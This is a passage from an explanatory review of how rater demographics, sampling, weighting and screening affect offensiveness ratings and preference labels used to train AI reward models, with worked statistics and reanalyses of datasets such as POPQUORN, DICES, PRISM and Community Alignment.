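| 70% / 30% | 16% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% / 10% | 64% | 82% | 18% |

Membership in a small group explains even less of the disagreement. Suppose a text insults a minority that makes up 5% of the rater pool, and 80% of its members call the text offensive, compared with 30% of everyone else. Membership explains only about 5% of the variance in ratings, despite the 50-point gap.

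The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In the example with equal groups, anyone who assumes that members of group 1 find the text offensive will be wrong about four in ten of them. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues gave a language model separate layers for demographic groups in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, in *Who and What?* (2026), count that paper among those that found no convincing evidence that demographics improve such models.

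A gap that explains 4% of the variance can still change the training data. If a developer takes a majority vote of five raters, a panel from group 1 will label the text offensive 68% of the time, and a panel from group 2 only 32% of the time.

### Ratings of Reddit comments

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, looked for differences between demographic groups' ratings in a new dataset, POPQUORN. For one of its four tasks, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample matched the U.S. population in sex, age and race. Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most.

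A regression predicted the ratings from gender, race, age and education, with a random intercept that gave each comment its own baseline. Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Scores did not differ significantly by gender or education.

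Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores the same comments had received in Ruddit, an older dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They took this as a sign that the Ruddit raters were mostly white.

The number of raters could explain this difference just as well. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a representative U.S. sample most of those come from white people and only one or two from Black people. An average of fewer ratings is noisier, so it correlates less with anything else. Even if all groups judged alike, a rough calculation from the published agreement (an alpha of 0.29) gives a correlation with the original scores of about 0.41 for a single rating per comment and about 0.64 for an average of six.

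### Why the significant effects disappeared

When Maurer and colleagues repeated the regression and then added a random intercept for each rater, none of the significant demographic effects remained significant. The table shows five of them. A difference usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the difference.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in points, without / with rater intercepts | Standard error, without / with rater intercepts |
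|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.16 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 / −0.40 | 0.08 / 0.28 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.23 / −0.23 | 0.06 / 0.21 |
| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.30 / −0.30 | 0.04 / 0.16 |
| Aged 60–64 | Over 65 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.18 |

Adding rater intercepts hardly changed the differences between racial groups, but it more than tripled the standard errors. Without the intercepts, the regression treats 50 ratings by one Black rater as 50 independent pieces of evidence about Black raters. If that person is strict, all 50 ratings will be high. The comparison is between a few dozen people in each group, however many comments each person rates.

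This is the problem of clustering by rater, and the design effect measures its size. For the difference between Black and Asian raters, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.6, so the variance grew by a factor of about 12.8. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) rho, where m is the number of ratings per person. With m = 50, rho is about 0.24, which means that about a quarter of the variance that comments and demographics leave unexplained lies between raters. For survey interviewers, the median rho is typically below 0.02.

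POPQUORN has too few raters for the reanalysis to establish whether the groups are alike. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to 0.50 points, which includes both no difference and a considerable one. Three of the age differences also came close to significance.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. Nine group differences were significant in a model without intercepts for raters and tweets, but only three clearly remained when these were added. Latino raters, people with only a high school education and people living in Africa labelled fewer tweets as sexist than their comparison groups did.

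Mohammadi and colleagues attribute roughly 79% of the variance to tweets, 13% to raters, and the remaining 8% to their model's residual error. They conclude that demographics account for that 8%, but residual error doesn't measure the effect of demographics.

### Group differences that depend on the text

A regression that only compares group averages can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose women call insults about women offensive more often than men do, and men call insults about men offensive more often than women do. The two groups may have the same average rating even though they disagree about almost every text. A model needs interaction terms to find such patterns, because they let the effect of a rater's characteristics depend on the text or on the rater's other characteristics.

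Maurer and colleagues tested hundreds of interactions in four English datasets on offensive, toxic or hateful language. Their models included the raters' characteristics, features of the texts such as the number of slurs or the length of the words, and random intercepts for raters and texts. They used a method that pushes weak and uncertain effects towards zero, then kept the interactions whose 90% interval excluded zero.

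| Dataset | Rater characteristics that survived on their own | An interaction that survived |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | None | Hateful words raised the ratings of older people more |
| Measuring Hate Speech | None | The effect of age depended on political ideology |
| D3CODE | Importance the rater attaches to protecting vulnerable people | Women rated texts with slurs related to prostitution higher |
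| CTDP | Whether the rater is fine with seeing the comment and whether it should be removed | The link between removal and toxicity depended on how important religion is to the rater |

In the second row, older raters gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. These differences cancelled out, so age had no clear effect on its own.

The attitudes in the CTDP dataset predict the ratings because the project asked raters about the same comment they were judging, and someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic. These answers are closer to a second measurement of the judgment than to an explanation of it. The D3CODE result is more informative because that questionnaire asked about general moral views.

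Some interactions may be due to chance in which raters received which texts. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters gave lower scores to texts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues inspected these texts and found that more Hindu raters than usual had received them and had mostly judged them not hateful.

To check for this problem in the D3CODE analysis, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves with similar backgrounds, who had judged the same texts, and fitted a separate model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both models. The difference in how Egyptian raters reacted to abusive words, for example, appeared in only one. An interaction found in a single group of raters is therefore weak evidence about other people with the same background.

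However, this strict method would probably miss a real but modest group difference, because the POPQUORN model had 455 candidate effects for 262 raters. The results show which effects are strong enough to stand out, but not how much the weaker ones explain together.

### Predicting one person and predicting many

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divided the variation among labels for the same text into variation between demographic groups and variation within them. No single characteristic, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES, the dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations.

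They also compared pairs of raters, who agreed on 63% to 71% of texts overall, depending on the dataset. Pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than mixed pairs. Because the two raters in a pair labeled the same text, this comparison also captures group differences that would cancel out in an average across texts. For two groups of equal size, a 3.1-point difference corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 points in how often the groups call a given text offensive. That gap is substantial for anyone who wants to know what each group thinks, but it explains very little of the disagreement between individuals.

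Wang and colleagues explain why demographics can still improve predictions of labels averaged over many people. An individual's label contains a large personal component that no demographic profile can predict. Averaging over n people divides the variance of this component by n but preserves the group's shared tendency.

The example with 60% and 40% shows how fast the balance shifts. For members of group 1, someone would predict 0.5 without knowing their group and 0.6 if they knew it. The table gives the expected squared error of both predictions.

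| Members of group 1 averaged | Error when predicting 0.5 | Error when predicting 0.6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 68% |

To test this, Wang and colleagues had language models predict whether each rater would call a text offensive. Some received only the text, some also received the rater's demographic profile, and some had to reason about how the profile might matter. The next table shows the average results for models that were given only instructions, without further training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two labels, so guessing gives 0.5.

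| Prediction | Measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual label | Balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Average of a group | Squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Average of all raters | Squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Majority of all raters | Balanced accuracy | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

Profiles made no real difference to predictions for individuals, and made those predictions slightly worse in trained models. They clearly reduced errors for groups, and reduced errors for the whole population even more.

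The improvement for the population is surprising because differences between groups should largely cancel out in an average over everyone. Part of the explanation may be that a model given only the text tends to give the same answer for every rater, so its averages lie close to 0 or 1. Adding profiles makes the answers vary, which brings the averages closer to the real ones even if the variation doesn't match the right groups.

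Another of their results supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly what share of people would find a text offensive, text-only models estimated it at below 10% for 37.1% of texts. That fell to 26.9% with profiles and 25.6% with reasoning, while the true figure was 16.8%. Mentioning a particular person apparently made the models more likely to predict disagreement.

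When the models reasoned about a rater's profile, they correctly identified which groups tend to call more texts offensive. They also predicted on which texts a group would depart from its usual tendency, but at most four percentage points better than chance. Randomly swapping profiles between raters would show how much of the overall improvement depends on having the right profile.

### Past ratings as a predictor

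If demographics explain little about individuals, the rest of the disagreement could be momentary noise or lasting differences between people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, provide evidence for lasting differences. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings and then tested it on people it had not seen in training. It received one of four kinds of information about the person:

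- nothing at all
- demographic characteristics
- some of the person's earlier ratings
- a value profile, which is a short description of the person's values that another language model had written from those earlier ratings

In the four largest of six datasets, earlier ratings clearly improved the predictions. The best model's value profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in OpinionQA, a set of U.S. opinion survey questions, where they helped considerably because political affiliation predicts political opinions well.

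Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters with similar profiles. In DICES, two clusters, one tolerant of offensive language and one sensitive to possible harm, preserved 60% of the useful information and predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. In OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the program had no access to people's politics.

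The two DICES clusters look much like lenient and severe raters. A rater's overall tendency to find conversations unsafe is easy to recognise from a few earlier ratings, but it evidently correlates with few demographic characteristics. This fits the POPQUORN reanalysis, in which raters differed a great deal but their demographics did not reliably predict how.

### Evidence that demographics matter

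The best statistical evidence for group differences comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The ratings covered five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Several group differences were still significant in a regression with random intercepts for participants.

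| Quality | Group and comparison group | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | 18% lower |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | 21% lower |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 28% higher |
| Sensitivity | Black raters, compared with white raters | 58% higher |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 27% higher |
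| Emotional awareness | Black raters, compared with white raters | 44% higher |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 41% lower |

These are 7 of 70 estimated differences, and chance alone would produce about three or four significant ones at the usual threshold. But three of the seven, those for stereotypical bias, helpfulness and Black raters' sensitivity scores, would remain significant after a strict correction for 70 tests.

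The study probably succeeded where POPQUORN failed because it had more raters. If its raters differed as much as POPQUORN's did, its 1,095 people with five ratings each would give a standard error about 40% smaller than POPQUORN's 262 people with 50 each, from fewer than half as many ratings.

Statistically significant differences between demographic groups can still be small. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the figure refers to odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, 18% lower odds give a comparable man a 45% chance. With groups of equal size, that five-point gap explains about 0.25% of the variance in ratings. Even the largest difference in the table, for helpfulness, would lower a 50% chance to 37% and explain only about 1.6% of the variance. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. The alpha for toxicity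 was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

Combinations of characteristics may explain more disagreement than each one does separately. According to Maurer and colleagues, Homan and colleagues (2024) found differences between intersecting groups, particularly those defined by race and gender. Homan and colleagues used DICES, in which single characteristics explained almost nothing. But the part of DICES with 350 conversations has only 123 raters, who fall into 48 combinations of gender, race, age and education. With two or three people per combination, it is hard to tell a group's shared view from the habits of its few members.

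*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that gives demographics a larger role. For each prediction, a router uses the text and the rater's identity and demographics to choose two or three of the model's specialised sub-networks. On three of five datasets (toxicity, offensiveness and doctors' communication), the model predicted ratings better than competing models for nearly every demographic group. It did worse than an ordinary language model on the safety ratings in DICES.

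The results cannot be attributed to demographics alone, because the model also received each rater's identity. In four of the datasets, at least 85% of the raters in the test had also appeared in training, so the model could learn their individual rating habits. The toxicity result is stronger evidence that demographics matter, because the overlap was only 40%. Training the same model with the rater's identity but without demographics would show what demographics add.

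Demographics can also matter when they explain little of the variance. Maurer and colleagues point out, citing Fleisig and colleagues' *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), that content moderators may care most about how a text is perceived by the people it attacks. In the earlier example, a minority of 5% overwhelmingly found an insult offensive, but group membership explained only about 5% of the variance. A majority vote would nearly always overrule this minority, even though its view matters to a developer who wants to protect it.

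### From toxicity ratings to preference labels

Most of this evidence concerns offensive or toxic text, and much of it comes from the same few datasets. Four of the studies above use POPQUORN, and the study on intersecting groups and three others use DICES. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate datasets.

Demographics may also affect preference labels differently from ratings, because a difference in a group's average rating cancels out when raters compare two responses, just as one rater's harshness does. Most of the effects in the studies by Pei and Jurgens and by Ali and colleagues are differences in average ratings, so they can't explain why raters prefer different responses.

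Demographic differences in how raters react to particular content carry over to preference comparisons. If hateful words bother older raters more, they will more often choose the response without them. Preferences could therefore show smaller or larger demographic differences than toxicity ratings, depending on how much groups differ in what they react to. The advantage of past ratings may also shrink, because in DICES they mainly revealed a rater's overall sensitivity, which would cancel out when the rater compares two responses.

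PRISM is the only dataset Sorensen and colleagues used that concerns preferences between chatbot responses. They paired the response each participant had chosen in the first turn of a conversation with the one that scored next highest, and tried to predict the choice. Earlier choices again seemed to help, and value profiles again contained more useful information than demographics, even though the demographic description covered 20 variables. But with about 8,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, the results were much noisier, and the researchers gave them less weight.

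People in different PRISM clusters wanted different things from a chatbot. One group appreciated simplicity, and another appreciated nuanced, comprehensive answers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that length was the most common source of disagreement in two preference datasets. A preference for short answers may have little to do with age or race.

PRISM cannot show how much of the disagreement between raters demographics explain, because its participants wrote their own prompts and did not judge the same responses. Demographic groups may also have chosen different topics, which would make their preferences look different even if they would have agreed when judging the same responses.

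Community Alignment, the dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, is better suited to the question. The paper that introduced it found, according to Ali and colleagues, that 21 language models varied less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. That comparison doesn't show how much of the human variation is between demographic groups.

Researchers could estimate how much disagreement demographics explain by repeating the comparison of same-group and mixed pairs of raters that Wang and colleagues made for offensive texts. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so the shared prompts would yield at least 116,000 pairs. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, researchers should shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times while keeping each rater's choices together. Shuffling profiles among individual labels would treat every choice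 as if it came from a different person, which was the error in the original POPQUORN analysis.

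## How rater pools differ from survey samples

Even small differences between demographic groups can bias labels if one group supplies too many of the raters. Survey institutes try to prevent this by choosing their samples carefully and weighting the responses afterwards. Developers mostly hire people who are available and want the work, so their rater pools rarely match any population. Weighting can correct only some of the differences.

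### How surveys choose people

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For example, an institute might draw 1,000 names at random from a national register. Because it knows each person's chance of selection, it can calculate how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth.

The people who answer may still differ from the population. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017), a survey of the encyclopedia's readers, distinguishes coverage bias, in which a survey cannot reach some people, from nonresponse bias, in which some selected people are more likely to answer than others. Both have equivalents in rating. A project with English instructions cannot reach people who don't read English, and most people who could join a rating platform never do. Participants also drop out. Of the 1,500 people who contributed to PRISM, 530 took part in the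 follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026).

### How selection shifts the answer

Low participation does not cause bias by itself. The bias arises when people who take part would answer differently from those who don't, and survey methodologists calculate it as

bias = covariance of participation and answer / mean participation

Participation is a person's probability of joining the pool. The answer is 1 if the person prefers response A and 0 if they prefer B. The covariance is the average of participation times answer, minus the product of the two averages.

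Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In group 1, 60% of people prefer A and 3% take part. In group 2, 40% prefer A and 1% take part. Within each group, participation does not depend on the answer.

1. Mean participation is (0.03 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.02, and the mean answer is 0.5.
2. The average of participation times answer is (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.011.
3. The covariance is 0.011 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001.
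4. The bias is 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05.

The pool therefore reports 55% where the population has 50%.

This bias hardly affects disagreement. Two raters from the pool disagree 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two random members of the population. In a very one-sided pool, though, raters can disagree much less often than the population does. If 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 preferred A, and all raters came from group 1, two raters would disagree only 18% of the time, even though the population would be evenly split.

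Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes. The cyclist may be more willing than others to label photos of possible parking violations, and also more likely to see a violation. The researchers expect preference labels to be especially prone to this bias because preferences are matters of opinion.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

Weighting gives more influence to people from underrepresented groups. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for weighting, describes post-stratification, in which each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, each group is half the population, but Group 1 makes up three quarters of the pool, so its raters get a weight of 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67. Group 2's raters get 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. The weighted result is 50%, which is correct.

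A researcher can also estimate each person's chance of taking part and weight that person by the inverse of that chance, as *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction* (2022) explains. If the chance is 3% in group 1 and 1% in group 2, each rater in group 2 gets three times the weight of a rater in group 1, which is the same correction.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The effective number of raters is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 raters with these weights, it is 750, so the estimate is only as precise as one from 750 equally weighted raters.

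Weighting also assumes that the people who take part resemble the rest of their group. Suppose people in group 2 who prefer A take part at a rate of 1.5%, and those who prefer B at 0.67%. The group's overall rate is still 1%, but 60% of its raters now prefer A. Because this matches the share in group 1, the pooled result is 60% both before and after weighting. To correct this, a developer would have to measure whatever made A's supporters more likely to take part. Eckman and colleagues point out that more research is needed on why people take up labelling.

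### Who the raters are

The most frequently cited rater pool, now several years old, is the group of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Only 19 of them answered a voluntary demographic survey. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 22% of these respondents, or about four people, were Filipino, another 22% were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American.

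Crowd platforms also have skewed pools of workers. Eckman and colleagues cite research from 2012 in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were younger and had lower incomes than the U.S. population. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a platform geared towards academic studies, and paid them £9 an hour. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they obtained samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Outside these two countries, Prolific's workers came disproportionately from Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 national studies with quotas that gave each world region similar representation. PRISM still contains only English speakers and too many white, Western and educated people.

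*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used both a survey sample and a rater pool in the same five countries. For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to match each country's population by age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race. For the Community Alignment dataset, a labelling company hired 3,603 raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

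The labelling company had demographic targets but missed them. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the raters' explanations.

After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Two other characteristics of the U.S. raters, shown in the table, changed little as a result of this selection.

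| U.S. raters | All 672 | Balanced subset of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or complete graduate degree | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Secondary school at most | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Left-leaning | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Right-leaning | 16.8% | 14.5% |

Left-leaning raters outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one, and balancing widened the gap slightly. The researchers warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

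The YouGov survey gives some idea of how much a pool's nationality matters. Participants chose between responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. Some responses expressed traditional values and others secular ones, while some emphasised security and others self-expression. Preferences for these values varied widely within each country, but their distributions were similar across countries. On such prompts, raters from the wrong country might still give roughly the right results. However, participants could also choose a standard response from the model Llama 3.3, and they did so 61% of the time in the United States, compared with 35% in India. Language may explain part of that gap, because participants read the responses in their own languages.

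According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. A contract with a labelling company typically runs for six weeks, and developers have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. Who is in the pool therefore depends partly on whom the company can find at that time. Some projects, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, also select raters for expertise.

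### What laboratories disclose

The public knows little about the raters behind commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers choose and implement values, found details of how OpenAI recruited and screened the InstructGPT raters, but none for GPT-4 or later work. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

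Papers on research datasets give more detail about raters. The Community Alignment paper, published by Meta, reports pay, workloads, training, removals and demographics by country. It does not disclose who rates responses for Meta's products.

In the United States, polling firms can join the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Members agree to disclose their question wording, recruitment and weighting. Eckman and colleagues report that polls by members have been more accurate than those by other firms, though this may be because careful firms are more willing to join. The researchers ask for similar disclosure in labelling, including the instructions and information about the raters.

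### Workloads, training and experience

Some raters have very heavy workloads. In Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, 115 raters made 169,352 comparisons, or about 1,470 each. The average per rater is about 65 for Community Alignment and 18 for PRISM.

When a pool has so few raters, each one's habits have a large influence, as the design effect shows, and weighting can increase that influence. Suppose 2 of 40 raters belong to a group that makes up 20% of a chatbot's users. To match that share, each needs a weight of 4 and then accounts for 10% of the weighted data. If both happen to like long answers, the data will suggest that the whole group does.

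Developers also train their raters, while survey institutes generally want the answers people would give without training. Community Alignment's raters first completed ten training tasks. Some tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Raters also had to explain their choices in writing, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. These measures probably led to more careful labeling, though requiring written explanations may also have excluded people who knew what they preferred but could not explain it well in English.

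Raters' preferences may also change with experience. Someone who has read a thousand chatbot responses may be tired of bullet points that a new user still finds helpful. Survey methodologists call a similar problem panel conditioning, in which people who take part in repeated surveys begin to answer differently. If all raters are experienced, weighting their ratings cannot recover the preferences of new users.

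Pay affects who joins a rater pool and may affect how they work. If people who need the money rate differently from others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will not correct for the difference.

### Screening by agreement

OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, whereas a survey institute would not drop respondents for disagreeing with its staff. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff on both tasks. They also scored candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so that question partly served as a substitute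 for demographic quotas.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as standard to screen raters by their agreement with experts and with other raters. This screening removes careless people, but also careful people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of candidates agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons, while the other 30% have different tastes and agree on 65%. To pass, a candidate must match the researchers on at least 30 of 40 comparisons. About 84% of the first group will pass but only 12% of the second, so the second group's share falls from 30% of candidates to 6% of raters.

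Suppose 80% of the majority but only 20% of the minority prefer a cautious response to a frank one. Among all candidates, 62% prefer the cautious response, and two people chosen at random disagree 47% of the time. Among the selected raters, 76% prefer it, and disagreement falls to 36%. A developer might take the higher agreement as a sign of better labels.

In the selection formula, the screening test makes participation depend directly on the answer. Weighting by age or nationality cannot correct for this if the excluded people have the same demographics as those who passed. Screening is reasonable when raters are supposed to apply the researchers' standard, but the resulting labels are weak evidence of what the public prefers.

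Community Alignment, by contrast, instructed raters to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Its attention tests had answers that did not depend on taste.

### False profiles and answers from language models

Weighting requires accurate information about raters. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that some crowdworkers give false demographic answers to protect their privacy. Even a few false answers can distort the data for a small group. If 20 of 1,000 raters belong to a minority and 2% of the others falsely claim to, about half of the raters recorded as members are not. Giving that group a weight of 3 also triples the influence of the false members.

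Some people also have a language model answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a high approval rate did not rule out suspected AI use.

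The samples are small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread, at least for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed them, which may mean that less experienced researchers had missed them.

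These findings do not show how often raters use a model to choose between two responses. Choosing takes one click, so a rater in a hurry may not bother with a model. In the drone survey, only 67.4% of suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. So many suspected users probably clicked through the closed questions themselves without reading carefully. Raters who must write explanations have more reason to use a model, and Community Alignment removed some raters suspected of doing so.

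If many raters did use the same model, they would agree with one another more often. Suppose people agree with one another and with the model 65% of the time, and the model always gives the same answer. Agreement would hardly change if 8% of raters relied on the model, but it would rise to about 90% if 84% did.

Screening raters by their agreement with others might favour those who secretly use a language model over those who do the work themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 U.S. crowdworkers classified texts with copying and pasting disabled, and they agreed with other human coders less than language models did.

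### Which population the labels should represent

A rater pool is biased only relative to a particular population. In the example with two groups, the pool reports 55%, while the figure for the whole population is 50%. But if members of group 1 are three times as likely as members of group 2 to use chatbots, they make up three quarters of users, and 55% is the correct figure for users.

Projects differ on which population their raters should represent. Community Alignment aimed to match its raters to the people who use generative AI in each country. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* argues that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, who may never use it. For instance, if bank staff use a chatbot to assess loan applications, its answers matter most to the applicants.

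To test how the choice of raters affects who benefits, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups from PRISM's U.S. sample, let each group pick the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. Groups of 100 men also picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by groups of 100 people of any gender. Models picked by groups of 100 white people suited the population as a whole better than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but suited non-white people less well. Even the most popular model would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random.

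Representativeness is the wrong aim when a question has a correct answer that most people don't know. A representative sample of adults would be a poor judge of whether a mathematical proof is valid or a drug dose is safe. For such questions, a developer wants participation to depend on how people would answer, because those who know more will answer differently. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the factual errors, and matching their demographics to the census would not have helped them find more.

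Experts are better suited to judging some qualities of a response than others. Doctors can say whether medical advice is safe, but patients may be better judges of whether it is clear or too blunt, so a project could ask each group a different question. A developer should also check which experts it has recruited, since doctors with time to rate chatbot responses may differ from other doctors.

### Tests of weighting on labels

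Weighting can work when the developer knows exactly how raters differ. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with labels for 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population flagged offensive language more readily than the other half, but only a third of the raters came from the readier half. Duplicating the labels from that third gave both halves equal influence. Models trained on the adjusted labels were about as accurate as models trained on a representative pool at predicting what share of people would flag a tweet. The adjustment made little difference to yes/no predictions, and across all tweets it did not help with the rarer category of hate speech. The test favoured the method because the researchers had created the difference between the halves themselves and knew which half each rater belonged to.

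Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried weighting on 57,750 real preference comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants. They trained Llama models on these comparisons without a separate reward model. A program calculated each participant's chance of being selected for a 145-person panel that matched U.S. adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The researchers trained one model on all the comparisons, weighted by these chances, and another only on the comparisons from one such panel. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge which model's answers better followed 75 principles that about 1,000 U.S. adults had helped to write.

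The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. This small gain may not come from better representation. The weighting also kept talkative participants from having more influence than others with the same chance of selection, and that alone could have improved the model. Comparing the weighted model with one that gave every participant equal influence, without demographic weights, would show how much the demographic weights added.

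The panel model did much better, winning 61.8% of comparisons with the unweighted model. Sana and colleagues see this as support for representative panels, but the cause seems to be something other than the demographic mix. By their own mathematics, training on a panel has the same objective as weighted training when averaged over all possible panels. If the mix were what mattered, the two methods should have done about equally well on average.

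The researchers drew only one panel, so its result may have been luck. The panel also supplied only 5,737 comparisons. Because all models received the same number of training updates, the panel model went through its data about 20 times and the weighted model only twice. The second-best model was trained on PRISM's own U.S. sample, which was also small. When Sana and colleagues shortened the training of both small-sample models, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, so repetition does not explain the whole advantage. Training on many panels, some matched to the population and others drawn at random, would separate the effect of representation from the effects of luck and dataset size.

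## What the reward model learns from biased and divided labels

Developers usually pool the raters' labels and train a single reward model on them. The model receives the prompt and the responses but not the rater's identity, so it has to give one score to a response that some raters liked and others rejected. If all the raters share a bias, it affects this score as if it were a difference in quality.

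### Two rater pools with the same labels

Suppose every rater in two pools compares response A with response B once. In the first pool, each rater chooses A with probability 0.6. In the second, 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. In both pools, 60% of labels favor A, so the reward model learns the same reward gap, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Agreement rates don't distinguish the pools either, because two different raters agree 52% of the time in both.

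Distinguishing the two pools requires having each rater label the same item more than once and recording who gave each label, because a rater in the first pool repeats their own choice 52% of the time, while a rater in the second always does.

A developer could satisfy everyone in the second pool by adapting the chatbot to each user, whereas always giving response A would disappoint the same 40% every time. Raters in the first pool have no lasting preference to adapt to.

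Taking a majority vote before training also distorts the gap. If a dataset has many pairs like this one and five raters vote on each, A wins the majority in 68% of them, and the learned gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

### How pooling becomes a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a momentary lapse. It proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

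The Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another response. If 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.
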